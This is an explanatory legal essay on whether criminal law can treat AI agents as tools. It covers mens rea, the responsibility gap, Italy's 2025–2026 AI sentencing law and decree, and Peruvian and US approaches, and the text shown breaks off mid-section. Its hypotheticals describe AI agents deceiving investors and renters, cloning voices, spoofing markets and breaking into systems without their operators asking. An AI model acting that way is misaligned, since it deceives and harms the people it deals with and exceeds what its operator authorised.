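# Treating AI as a tool in criminal law when AI agents choose their own actions

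## What makes someone guilty, and what it means to call AI a tool

Criminal law in most countries treats an artificial intelligence (AI) system as a tool, so a crime committed through it is the crime of the person who used it. Under this tool view, a fraudster who clones a voice with AI to trick a bank has committed fraud, and the software is no more guilty than the telephone.

The view that AI is a tool is harder to apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through several steps, choosing their actions and using software or services to carry them out. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it running and gives it its goal. Its developer is the company or person that builds or trains it, and a developer testing its own agent is also the operator. Even if the operator asks for something lawful, the agent can break the law while doing it. Whether anyone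 has then committed a crime depends on rules much older than computers, about what a person did, what resulted from it and what the person had in mind.

### Conduct, causation and fault

Most serious crimes require conduct and fault. Those that consist in bringing about a result, such as homicide, require causation too.

Conduct means that the accused did something. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states drew on in rewriting their criminal law, guilt has to rest on a voluntary act, which excludes reflexes and movements during sleep. Failing to act counts only if the offence itself covers the failure or some law imposes a duty to act. An operator who watches an AI agent go wrong and leaves it running has only failed to stop it, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the launch as the voluntary act or find a duty to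 step in.

Causation links the conduct to the harm. Under the usual test, described in the Law Commission of England and Wales's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025), conduct causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it and was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of it. A driver who knocks a cyclist down has caused the broken leg. If lightning then sets fire to the hospital and the cyclist dies, the driver has not caused the death, even though the cyclist would otherwise have been at home, because the lightning is an intervening cause. The Commission thinks defendants might be able to argue in the same way that an AI output nobody predicted broke the chain of causation.

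Fault is the guilty state of mind that an offence requires. Lawyers also call it mens rea. The *Model Penal Code* has four levels, and driving supplies an example of each:

- Intention (the Code's word is "purposely"): the result is what the person is trying to bring about. A driver steers into a rival's parked bicycle to wreck it.
- Knowledge: the person is practically certain that the result will follow, whether or not they want it. A driver in a hurry finds a bicycle lying across the exit of a car park and drives over it.
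- Recklessness: the person goes ahead while aware of a serious and unjustified risk. A driver overtakes on a blind bend, knowing that a car may be coming and hoping that none is.
- Negligence: the person is unaware of such a risk but ought to have noticed it. A driver who has not looked at the tyres for years sets off on bald ones and skids.

Proof of a higher level of fault also satisfies a lower one. Where an offence does not specify a level, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is a crime only where a legislature has made it one. Even then, the lapse must be a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do. Some offences, mostly minor ones, require no fault, which is called strict liability.

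Many European systems draw the line between intention and carelessness in a different place. Someone who foresees a possible harm and accepts it acts intentionally, with what is called conditional intent (dolus eventualis). The driver on the blind bend who thinks "if somebody is coming, too bad" has this intent. A driver who sees the same danger but trusts that the road is clear is only negligent. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, similarly describes negligence as covering a person who could foresee the result but did not accept it. What an American lawyer calls recklessness can therefore be an intentional crime in Europe, or no crime at all if it counts as negligence and the offence requires intention.

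### What a tool leaves to its user

Using a gun does not change what makes someone guilty. The shooter pulls the trigger, the bullet goes where the barrel points, and the only mind involved is the shooter's. A computer virus is a slightly harder case, because it copies itself without further action by its author and reaches machines the author has never heard of. But it carries out instructions that its author wrote, and its author knew what they were when releasing it. Much AI crime has the same structure. The scholars Hayward and Maas, whose classification Sachoulidou adopts, call it crime with AI, where a person uses the system as a tool, like a knife. They separate it from crimes on AI, such as tampering with a system's training data, and from crimes by AI, where the system is an intermediary between a person and the harm.

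Courts long ago extended the idea of an instrument to human beings. An innocent agent is someone who carries out a crime for another without being guilty, such as a child or a deceived messenger. Suppose a poisoner relabels a vial as medicine and a nurse injects it, killing a patient. The law treats the injection as the poisoner's act, and the poisoner is guilty of murder. Civil-law countries and international criminal law have a counterpart in indirect perpetration, which means committing a crime through another person. The doctrine looks promising for AI because it allows an instrument to move about, talk and make small decisions, such as which arm to inject, while the person behind it remains guilty. But it only transfers conduct from one person to another, so the person behind the act must already be at fault, as the poisoner was in wanting the death.

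A legislature can also punish the choice of instrument by making it an aggravating circumstance, which is a fact that raises the sentence for an offence. Carrying a weapon during a robbery is a common one, and using AI could be another. Such a rule doesn't help when the difficulty is finding someone guilty of the underlying offence, because the prosecution must still prove that offence.

Accomplice liability requires another person who committed the crime. An accomplice intentionally helps or encourages that crime, as a lookout does during a bank robbery. Someone who assists an AI agent is therefore not an accomplice if no human being committed the offence.

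Companies become guilty through attribution, the legal step by which one party's conduct counts as another's. The Law Commission explains that in England a company is generally liable only if a court can attribute a human being's acts and state of mind to it, unless a statute provides another route. American federal law is broader. The US Supreme Court upheld corporate criminal liability in 1909, and *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) recounts that courts hold a company liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs. Both approaches attribute a human's guilt to the company, so if an AI agent has replaced the employee, there may be no guilt to attribute.

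### Steps that nobody listed

An AI agent turns a goal into steps its operator did not choose. In the Law Commission's example, a person asks an agent to plan and book a holiday, and the agent picks a destination, searches for rooms, keeps to the budget, pays for flights and saves the boarding passes. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a case where a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent, CreatorBot, creates further agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. The user's request was lawful and did not mention copying.

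Campedelli (2025) argues in *A Criminology of Machines* that this is reason enough to stop thinking of AI only as something criminals use. Research on AI and crime has mostly treated humans as the ones who direct the crime and benefit from it, which Campedelli says now fits only part of what AI systems do. This is a claim about how to study crime, and it does not follow that the law of guilt must change as well. A holiday agent that books a flight has made a choice in some sense, but the customer still bought the ticket. The problem arises when an agent makes a criminal choice that its operator did not make. Such a choice is an unspecified act, meaning a harmful act that the agent chose and no person asked for.

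How much trouble it causes to treat an AI agent as a tool depends on what the operator foresaw. One offence the Law Commission uses as an example is section 89 of the UK Financial Services Act 2012, which broadly makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement in order to draw someone into an investment agreement. Suppose a company has an AI agent write to its investors.

In one version, a director tells the agent to describe a failing fund as guaranteed. The director has specified the harmful act, so it makes no legal difference that the agent composed the sentences, just as it would make no difference if a secretary who knew nothing about the fund had typed them.

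In another version, the director only tells the agent to bring in money, but has read last month's letters, seen that some of the returns in them were invented, and lets the agent carry on. The director did not ask for a lie but did foresee one, and section 89 covers recklessness, so there is a good case for guilt. An offence that required intention would be harder to prove in England or the United States, while a court applying conditional intent would ask whether the director had accepted the lies in order to get the money. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a prosecutor might even be able to prove knowledge, because being aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it.

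In the Commission's version of the case, the system has learned that false statements persuade investors better than true ones. It writes and sends the letters with no human input, nobody checks them, and no employee knows what they contain. To convict the company, a prosecutor would have to show that it knew the statements were false, or that it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. The Commission thinks both may be difficult. If the prosecutor can prove neither, there is no crime, even though investors have signed agreements because of false statements. A company that was merely careless would not be guilty either, because section 89 requires at least recklessness.

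A case can quickly move from one of the last two versions to the other. If an investor's complaint reaches the director, a harm that nobody foresaw becomes one that the director foresees, even though the agent and its instructions haven't changed.

### Why an AI system cannot be the defendant

Where no human being is guilty, prosecutors cannot charge the AI system instead. An AI system is property and has no legal personality, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which human beings have and legislatures have also given to companies. The Law Commission concludes that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, so the law has to look for a person or company behind it. The definitions in the *Model Penal Code* also exclude AI systems, because a "person" is a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, and an "act" is a bodily movement.

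Several US states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Cody Maynard, an Oklahoma state representative, expressed the tool view when he said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", as quoted in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

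The law could answer differently. Legal systems create legal personality, and the Law Commission points out that they have given forms of it to temples in India and to a river in New Zealand. Argentina's government has proposed a law on "non-human corporations" that would extend it to AI. According to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), the proposal was still a bill in late September 2026, and experts feared that it would make the country a laboratory of artificial impunity. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reported that the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, so people would still be responsible for the company. The Law Commission also lists the risk of impunity among the reasons against personality for AI, since developers could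 use the system as a shield. Some scholars would nonetheless punish AI systems directly, an idea that Krook (2026) rejects in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, partly because it is difficult to assign intent to an artificial entity.

### The responsibility gap

The worry that nobody may be answerable for what a machine does is older than AI agents. Andreas Matthias gave it the name it still has in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument starts from the premise that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, meaning what they knew about and could have decided differently. With ordinary machines, the operating manual divides control between the manufacturer and the user. For example, the person who lit a candle is responsible if it burns normally and sets fire to the curtains, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

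A machine that learns upsets this division. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, remembers which kinds were easy to cross, and steers accordingly. It falls into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the decision rested on what the vehicle had recorded on Mars. In another example, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child. Learning by trial and error requires errors, so the maker cannot promise to remove them all. On Matthias's account, the programmer has gone from writing each instruction to creating "software organisms" whose exact code no one can check. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

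Matthias deliberately did not separate moral from legal responsibility, and most of the examples are accidents that no prosecutor would pursue. The argument also relies on machines that change after they leave the factory. But an AI agent can surprise its operator even if its underlying model stays fixed, because its steps depend on how someone worded the goal and on what the agent comes across while pursuing it. The operator therefore still loses control, though for a different reason than the one Matthias gave.

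The usual reply is that someone always built the system or switched it on. Claggett, a lawmaker arguing for an Ohio bill against AI personhood, told News From The States that courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". This is right about conduct, because launching an agent is a voluntary act and the harm would not have happened without it. But it doesn't establish fault. A person who launches an agent to book a holiday, with no idea that it will break into the hotel's computers, has acted voluntarily but without a guilty mind.

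A better version of the reply is that the operator is at fault for launching the agent at all, because everybody now knows that AI agents do unexpected things and whoever launches one has accepted that risk. The Law Commission comes close to this in its discussion of civil negligence, where it remarks that "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected". As a rule of criminal law, this would go too far, because it would make every operator reckless about every crime an agent could commit. The *Model Penal Code* requires awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the particular thing the offence forbids. Sachoulidou, citing the legal scholar Beck, likewise doubts that a general sense that the system might cause damage is enough for intention. Guilt therefore depends largely on how specific the foresight has to be. An operator who has read that this agent guesses passwords when it cannot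 log in is in a much worse position than one who has read that AI can be unpredictable.

It may sometimes be impossible to find anyone who launched an agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the case of an AI with no identifiable human owner. The legal scholar Seán Boddy and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), cite the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They distinguish cases where the person behind an agent is hidden from cases where there is none. A hidden operator is a problem of evidence, as it is when police investigate anonymous hackers. An agent with nobody behind it would be an exception to the reply, but a person probably started even that agent for some purpose, and the question would again be what that person foresaw.

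Sources also disagree about whether a gap would be bad. The Law Commission observes that plenty of harm done by humans is not a crime either, and says the test should be whether a given gap defeats the purposes of criminal law. Sachoulidou is more willing to accept a gap, arguing that where nobody could have predicted the harm, admitting the gap is better than stretching causation until the human in the loop becomes "a mere object of liability". That argument is persuasive for the robot dog but less so for the investor letters. If an employee had written them, the employee would be guilty and the company might be too. If an agent writes them, the company can keep the investors' money with no one to convict, and unless the law treats not checking as a fault, the company has a reason to go on not checking.

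## Italy's heavier sentences for crimes committed by means of AI

Italy changed part of its criminal law to address AI in 2025 and continued to treat AI as a tool. Law 132/2025, which took effect on 10 October 2025, lengthens sentences, under certain conditions, for people who use AI systems to commit crimes. It also required the government to determine within a year how criminal liability should depend on a person's control over an AI system. The government issued a decree in September 2026, but it covers less than the law required.

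### When AI aggravates an offence

Article 61 of the Italian Criminal Code lists circumstances that aggravate offences in general, such as acting from trivial motives or abusing a public office. Law 132/2025, printed in the official journal, Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), adds the use of AI systems to the list, provided that at least one of these conditions holds:

- The AI was an insidious means, because of its nature or the way the offender used it. For example, a father sends money after a call in what sounds like his daughter's voice.
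- The use of AI hindered public or private defence, meaning that it made it harder for the authorities or the victim to stop the crime. Software that rewords a scam message every time a spam filter catches it would probably qualify.
- The use of AI made the consequences of the offence worse. An extortionist's agent might copy stolen photographs to hundreds of websites before the victim can get any of them taken down.

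The legislature has applied mostly familiar wording to AI, so judges have some case law to work from. The Code already punishes murder more heavily when the killer uses poison or "another insidious means", and Article 61 covers offenders who exploit a time, a place or a victim's age in a way that hinders defence.

Using AI is therefore not enough to trigger the general increase in sentence. For example, having a chatbot correct the spelling in a fraudulent begging letter does not make the letter more insidious. Negri writes in *New anti-deep fake law* that judges will have to decide case by case, possibly with the help of experts, whether the software helped to catch the victim off guard.

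The law sets higher prison ranges for three offences when the offender commits the offence, or carries out the deception, by means of AI. The prosecution does not have to prove any of the conditions in Article 61. The table shows the new ranges beside the ordinary ones.

| Offence | Ordinary range | Range with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agiotage: false news or sham deals that could move the price of unlisted securities | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 7 years |
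| Market manipulation: the same kind of conduct with listed securities | 1 to 6 years in the statute's text | 2 to 7 years |
| Interfering with someone's political rights, such as voting, by deception | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 6 years |

Law 132/2025 also created a separate offence of spreading deepfakes, which are falsified images, videos or voices realistic enough to pass as genuine. It carries one to five years in prison if the deepfake causes unjust harm to a person who did not consent to its circulation. A judge cannot add the general increase to this sentence, because AI is part of the definition of the offence and Article 61 excludes any circumstance that is already an element of the crime.

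### What the increase does to a sentence

In Italy, ordinary fraud carries six months to three years in prison and a fine. When the law does not specify the increase for an aggravating circumstance, Article 64 of the Code allows up to a third. The judge first sets the sentence the fraud would receive without the circumstance, then increases it.

Suppose a judge settles on 21 months for a man who cloned a voice to obtain €20,000. The increase can add at most 7 months, for a total of 28. Italian judges can generally suspend a prison sentence only if it is no longer than two years, so the full increase would normally rule out a suspension he might well have received.

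The increase can also disappear, because under Article 69 the judge weighs aggravating circumstances against mitigating ones. Repaying the victim in full before the trial is a mitigating circumstance. If the man did so and the judge thinks the repayment and the use of AI balance out, the sentence stays at 21 months. If the repayment outweighs the use of AI, the sentence falls by up to a third, to as little as 14 months.

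For market manipulation committed by means of AI, the law replaces the whole sentencing range. Going by the statute's text, the minimum prison sentence doubles from one year to two, while the maximum rises by a sixth, from six years to seven, so the proportional increase is largest for the least serious cases. The maximum fine rises from €5 million to €6 million.

An earlier law may reverse this result for market manipulation. Law 262/2005, on the protection of savings, doubled the penalties in the finance statute that contains the offence, which puts the ordinary range at 2 to 12 years. If that doubling applies to the ordinary offence but not to the new AI range, a manipulator who used AI faces a maximum of seven years, compared with twelve for one who did not. The legislature is unlikely to have intended this. Agiotage is not affected, because it is in the Civil Code, which the doubling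 did not change.

### When the agent picks the deception

The rule is easy to apply when someone clones a voice on purpose, but harder when the operator lets an AI agent choose the method.

Suppose a woman advertises non-existent holiday flats on Lake Garda and tells an AI agent to collect as many deposits as it can, without saying how. The agent's emails get few replies, so it finds recordings of a well-known local letting agent, clones the voice and phones people, forty of whom pay.

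She is very likely guilty of fraud. The offence requires tricks that lead someone into a mistake and produce an unjust profit, and she wanted that. She did not choose the trick, but any trick is enough. The innocent-agent rule would lead to the same result if she had hired a caller who believed the flats were real.

Whether the cloned voice adds to her sentence depends on Article 59 of the Code. Until 1990, an aggravating circumstance counted against offenders even if they didn't know of it. Now it counts only if they knew of it, or if their ignorance or mistake about it was negligent. It is open to argument what she must have known or negligently missed. She certainly knew that an AI system was making the approaches. But the circumstance also includes the fact that makes the use of AI worse than ordinary, which here is the cloned voice. To apply the whole clause, a court would also have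 to ask whether she knew about the voice, or was negligent in not knowing.

On that reading, the outcome depends largely on how she ran the agent. If it had cloned a voice the month before and she had heard the recording, she knew about the cloning. If the recordings were on a page of her account that she never opened, a prosecutor would say that someone who sends an agent to take money from strangers should check what it tells them, and a court could realistically find her negligent. If she had picked a text-only service and the agent obtained a voice tool by itself, she might avoid the increased sentence and still be convicted of the fraud. The same test applies to a partner who only supplied the bank account.

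Her lawyer can also argue that the voice was the trick that made this a fraud, so counting it again as an insidious means would punish the same trick twice. The prosecutor can answer that fraud requires only a trick of some kind, not an AI system that the victim has no reason to suspect. Neither argument is obviously right, and prosecutors may prefer to rely on one of the other conditions, such as the agent making calls too quickly for warnings to reach people.

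In a variation of this case, the flats are real and the owner asks the agent to fill them for August. The agent discovers that people book faster if it promises them a private beach, but there is no beach. The owner has never read the messages.

This owner's carelessness would be enough for the aggravating circumstance but not for fraud. Under Article 42 of the Code, more serious offences require intention unless the law expressly provides for a negligent version, and there is no negligent fraud. Intention in Italy includes conditional intent, so the owner would be guilty if they had foreseen the lies and accepted them for the sake of the bookings. An owner who never thought about the lies has committed no fraud, so there is no sentence to increase. Negligence can therefore make an operator answerable for a method they didn't specify, but only if the prosecution proves that they intended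 the crime.

Italy's judiciary council, the Consiglio superiore della magistratura, saw this difficulty before the law took effect. In an opinion that Negri quotes, it warned that a person might delegate to a self-learning system even the choice of which offence to commit, which would obviously make the mental element hard to prove. It also gave the example of a machine-learning trading agent that, in market simulations, took up spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of carrying them out in order to move the price. A trader who notices the spoofing and keeps the program running because it is profitable can be guilty of market manipulation, and the range of two to seven years then applies. A trader who has no idea is not guilty, because market manipulation also requires intention, so the heavier range does not apply.

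No Italian court appears to have published a judgment applying the new circumstance yet. Because it increases sentences, it cannot apply to acts committed before it took effect on 10 October 2025, and few later cases will have completed investigation and trial. The points about Article 59 and double counting are therefore arguments about how the clause should work.

### Does the clause punish the technology?

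One objection to the law is that it increases a sentence because of the tool used, even when the harm is the same. Suppose two fraudsters each phone a pensioner, pretend to be her grandson and take €5,000. One is a gifted mimic and the other uses software. The calls sound alike, yet only the second fraudster faces the increase. If a sentence should reflect what someone did to the victim and how guilty they are, it is hard to see why the second should be longer.

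Defenders can reply that the general clause applies only where AI made the crime harder to detect, harder to resist or more damaging, which are all ordinary reasons for a longer sentence. They can add that anyone can now use a voice-cloning program to imitate voices, a skill few impostors have, and that an agent can make thousands of calls while a human mimic has to make them one at a time. Criminal law has long punished robbery with a gun more heavily than unarmed robbery because of what the gun makes possible.

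This reply is partly right, but it doesn't account for a human mimic, who is just as insidious and hard to resist. It also puts too much weight on scale. Italian judges could already consider the number of victims, because Article 81 of the Criminal Code lets them punish a series of offences committed under one plan with up to three times the sentence for the most serious one. The new aggravating circumstance is most useful where a single victim had no chance of seeing through the deception. In other cases it may mostly repeat what judges could already do.

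The objection is much stronger against the special ranges. Two traders might place the same false orders in the same shares, one using rules a programmer wrote and the other using a model that learned from data. Law 132/2025 takes its definition of an AI system from the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, which defines such systems by their capacity to infer how to produce their outputs. The learned model probably meets that definition and the hand-written program probably doesn't. The traders' sentences would then differ because of how their software works, even if the market suffered the same damage. Worse, a trader who uses a chatbot to polish a false press release has arguably committed the offence by means of AI, and the text doesn't require the polish to have made any difference. A court could read "by means of" as requiring AI to have played a real part in the manipulation.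 That would exclude trivial uses of AI, but the two trading programs would still fall under different ranges.

Neither version does much to influence an operator like the owner of the real flats. A longer sentence may discourage people who have decided to commit fraud from using AI to do it. Someone who doesn't expect to commit a crime has no reason to think about the sentence, so it won't make them read the agent's messages more carefully.

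### The decree on control

To deal with such cases, Article 24 of Law 132/2025 gave the government the power to adopt legislative decrees on the unlawful creation and use of AI systems. Italy's parliament can delegate this power if it sets a deadline and lays down principles, and the decrees then have the force of a statute. The deadline was 10 October 2026, twelve months after the law entered into force.

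One principle in Gazzetta Ufficiale calls for new offences of intentionally or negligently failing to adopt or update safety measures for AI systems, where the failure creates a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state. Another calls for clearer criteria for attributing criminal liability to people, and so-called administrative liability to companies, for offences involving AI. These criteria must take account of how much control the *agente* actually had over the system. In Italian criminal law, the *agente* is the person who commits the act, not an AI agent.

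Effective control is an attractive criterion because it distinguishes between people whom a rule about launching or owning a system would treat alike. The woman with the imaginary flats could choose the agent's tools, read its messages and stop it within seconds. A customer who buys a finished booking service may be able to do little more than switch it on or off. Scholars have proposed control as a test of responsibility for the same reason. But if low control means low liability, operators could reduce their risk of conviction by giving the agent more freedom and monitoring it less. A sensible version of the test would count both the control the operator exercised and the control they could reasonably have kept.

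Others wondered whether the delegation would go further than its text suggested. In the subtitle of *Prime riflessioni sulla delega al Governo*, Maiello (2025) asked whether Italy was moving towards criminal liability for an "artificial" act.

The government met the deadline. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that the Council of Ministers gave final approval on 4 August 2026, and that Legislative Decree 160/2026, dated 9 September, appeared in the official journal on 15 September and applies from 30 September. Much of the decree concerns police use of AI and compensation claims. Its main addition to the Criminal Code is Article 437-bis.

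The new offence covers people who fail to adopt the technical safety or human oversight measures required for high-risk AI systems, if the failure endangers life or safety. The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that rank emergency patients by urgency and certain systems used in recruitment or in running power and water supplies. The penalty is one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the failure endangers state security. Unlawfully altering such a system carries two to six years, or three to ten if the alteration endangers state security.

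In its report on the draft, part of Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the government said it modelled the offence on the existing crime of failing to install equipment that prevents accidents at work, and that the offence targets the human omission, not the system. The offence covers everyone from the designers of a high-risk system to its professional users. It also covers negligence, but the draft limited this to gross negligence so that not every departure from technical standards in a fast-changing field would be a crime. The penalty for gross negligence is a sixth to a third lower, so conduct that would deserve three years if intentional would bring 24 to 30 months.

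Suppose a hospital manager puts a patient-ranking system into use without arranging for anyone to check it, although the rules require human oversight. The system malfunctions and sends a patient with a heart attack to the back of the queue, where a nurse happens to notice him. The manager can be guilty if the lapse was bad enough to be gross negligence, even though the patient survived, because the offence consists in the missing oversight and the danger that followed. Nobody needs to prove that the manager foresaw this mistake or to treat the system's ranking as the manager's own decision.

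This closes part of the responsibility gap by making a failure to check a crime in itself. But it does not help with the holiday flats, or with a company whose agent invents investment returns. An agent that writes sales messages is not normally a high-risk system, and the danger it creates is to people's money. The draft also describes the missing measures as ones that would prevent alterations in how a system works, so a prosecutor might struggle to apply it to an agent that is working as designed and lies because that is the quickest way to its goal.

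The decree makes even less use of the criterion of effective control. The government's report on the draft mentions the principle on attribution only in connection with companies and leaves out the half that concerns human beings. Even for companies, the report does not explain how to measure control. The draft simply added two offences, Article 437-bis and the deepfake offence, to the list for which a company can be liable under Legislative Decree 231/2001, Italy's statute on corporate responsibility. For Article 437-bis, the draft set a penalty of 600 to 1,000 units, or about €155,000 to €1.55 million at the statute's values. It also provided for measures such as a ban on public contracts but deliberately ruled out closing the business down.

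Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* explains how company liability works now that the decree is in force. A company is not liable for an isolated algorithmic error. It can be liable only if a manager or subordinate committed one of the listed offences in its interest or to its advantage. Saving money on safety checks or getting a product to market sooner can be such an advantage. Outsourcing the technical work does not automatically protect the company. These rules are sensible for a company that cuts corners, but like the English and American ones they depend on a human's guilt.

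### Peru and the United States

Peru passed a law with a similar aim a few months before Italy. Law 32314, of April 2025, amended the Criminal Code and the statute on computer crime to make the use of AI an aggravating factor. When it is a general aggravating circumstance, judges divide the statutory range into thirds and, if there are no mitigating circumstances, sentence within the top third. Ordinary fraud carries one to six years, so the top third runs from four years and four months to six years. A general circumstance can therefore raise a Peruvian sentence sharply but not above the ordinary maximum, whereas in Italy the increase of a third can raise a three-year maximum for fraud to four years.

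US federal law has no general sentence increase for using AI in a crime. Judges start from the US Sentencing Guidelines, which give each offence a numerical level and convert it into a range of months. The ranges have been advisory since 2005. For fraud, the 2024 Guidelines add two levels if the offence involved "sophisticated means", defined as especially complex or intricate conduct in carrying out or hiding the crime. A typical example is using shell companies or offshore accounts to hide money.

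A first offender whose fraud is at level 19, mostly because of the amount lost, faces a range of 30 to 37 months. An increase of two levels, to 21, raises the range to 37 to 46 months, adding 7 months at the bottom and 9 at the top. The increase can be larger for small frauds, because the rule sets a minimum of level 12. A first offender at level 7 would go from a range of 0 to 6 months to one of 10 to 16 months.

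The rule applies regardless of the technology used, so it avoids the Italian problem of treating a human mimic and a machine differently. A prosecutor can argue that a voice-cloning scheme run across several countries was sophisticated, but the same is true of an equally elaborate scheme that uses actors. AI does create a new puzzle, because it makes complicated schemes easy to carry out. A teenager who types one sentence into an agent might set off an intricate scheme with dozens of false identities, even though the teenager's own part in it was simple.

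Since 2015 the Guidelines have applied the increase only if the defendant "intentionally engaged in or caused" the sophisticated conduct. The Sentencing Commission, which writes the Guidelines, added this requirement so that minor participants would not receive longer sentences just because others in the scheme had used sophisticated methods. Applied to agents, it is harder for prosecutors to meet than the test in Article 59 of the Italian Code. In Italy, the woman with the imaginary flats could receive a heavier sentence for negligently failing to notice the cloned voice. An American prosecutor would have to argue that by letting the agent choose its own methods she had intentionally caused whatever elaborate scheme it came up with. That argument is plausible if she expected something elaborate, but weak if she thought it would send a few emails.

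In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then US deputy attorney general, announced in a speech at Oxford that federal prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences for crimes that the misuse of AI had made significantly more dangerous. She compared AI to a firearm, and said the Justice Department would ask for changes to the federal Sentencing Guidelines if the existing increases proved inadequate. In September 2024 the department revised its guidance on corporate compliance programmes, so that prosecutors deciding how to treat a company also consider how it manages the risks of the AI it uses. The Sentencing Commission did not add an AI increase to the Guidelines in its next round of changes, which it sent to Congress in April 2025. In November 2025 Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced a bill to raise the maximum penalties for fraud committed with AI.

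Monaco's comparison with firearms fits a fraudster who chooses AI because it is dangerous. It is a weaker fit for someone who operates an AI agent, because the longer sentence punishes a robber's decision to bring a gun, and the operator may have decided only to use a convenient program.

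## The innocent-agent rule and Utah's law on causing AI to commit an offence

A longer prison sentence doesn't help a prosecutor who cannot find a guilty person, and an operator may have typed only one line before an AI agent did the rest unattended. Common-law courts faced a similar problem long before computers. They developed the innocent-agent rule, which treats a deceived messenger's act as the act of the person who used the messenger. In 2024, Utah enacted a similar rule for generative AI.

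### A bottle on the mantelpiece

Catherine Michael wanted to kill her baby son. She gave his nurse a bottle of laudanum, a solution of opium, and told her to give him a teaspoonful every night as medicine. The nurse thought he didn't need it and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where another child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. At her trial for murder in 1840, Michael argued that the other child had caused the death, but the judges held that Michael had. Legum's *R. v. Michael* explains that the other child was only an involuntary agent, so it was as though Michael had given the poison herself.

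In the usual textbook example, the innocent agent does exactly what was planned. In the Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007), a man asks a messenger to deliver a parcel that, unknown to the messenger, contains a bomb, and the man is guilty of murder when it kills the recipient. In Michael's case, the baby died as she intended, but not in the way she had planned. The nurse ignored Michael's instructions, and a child Michael had not involved gave the baby a dose she had not chosen. Michael was still guilty, because she wanted the baby to die and had supplied the poison for that purpose. An operator is in much the same position if they want a crime to happen and an AI agent brings it about in a way nobody planned.

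The intermediary doesn't have to be passive. English law can treat someone as innocent because they are under ten, legally insane, acting under duress or unaware of what makes the act a crime. In one of the Law Commission's examples, an adult gives a loaded gun to a nine-year-old, knowing that he wants to hurt somebody badly. The adult can be guilty of the shooting even though the child had his own plan.

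American law has the same rule. Section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code covers a person who, with the fault the offence requires, "causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct". The Hawaii Revised Statutes contain it almost word for word. A prosecutor who relies on the rule has to prove that:

- the defendant caused the conduct, which means more than making it possible or encouraging it;
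- the defendant had the fault that the offence requires, such as Michael's intention to kill;
- whoever carried out the conduct was not guilty of the offence.

No court can convict an AI agent, so the intermediary's innocence is not in dispute and the arguments will be about cause and fault. The Law Commission recommended a statutory version of the rule, which Parliament has not enacted. Under it, the defendant would have to intend to cause somebody to carry out the conduct. That would exclude an operator who merely took the risk that an AI agent would act criminally.

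### Offences that describe an act

The rule fits some offences better than others. Murder requires causing a death, so a court hardly needs the rule to convict someone who kills with a machine. Other offences require a particular act, which the person behind the crime may not have performed.

In *Cogan and Leak*, an English case from the 1970s, Leak had terrified his wife into submitting to sex with Cogan, who believed that she consented. Cogan's belief meant he was not guilty of rape, but the court upheld Leak's conviction, partly because he had used Cogan as an innocent agent. The legal scholar Glanville Williams thought that calling Leak the perpetrator was a "violent wrench of the English language", because Cogan had had the intercourse. The Law Commission adds that the innocent-agent rule should not make someone guilty of an offence that only certain people can commit. For example, a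 bachelor who tricks a married man into a second wedding can't be guilty of bigamy as its perpetrator, since he is not married himself.

The court's second basis for convicting Leak was that he had "procured" the act. Procuring is an unusual form of accomplice liability because English courts have applied it even where the person who carried out the act was not guilty, although an accomplice generally needs a guilty principal. But procuring still involves a human being carrying out the act, so it does not obviously extend to software.

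Many of the offences an AI agent might commit are defined by an act, such as making a false statement or entering a computer without permission. If an operator types "raise some money" and the agent lies to raise it, the operator has not personally made a false statement. To convict the operator, a court must treat the agent's message as the operator's own. This is easier to justify than the result in *Cogan and Leak*, because people already make statements through secretaries, recorded messages and automatic replies. It is easy to accept if the operator wanted the lie, but much harder otherwise.

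### A free choice breaks the chain

The rule's most important limit is the word "causes." In 1996 a man named Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for Marco Bosque, who wanted something to make him sleep. Bosque injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but in 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned the conviction.

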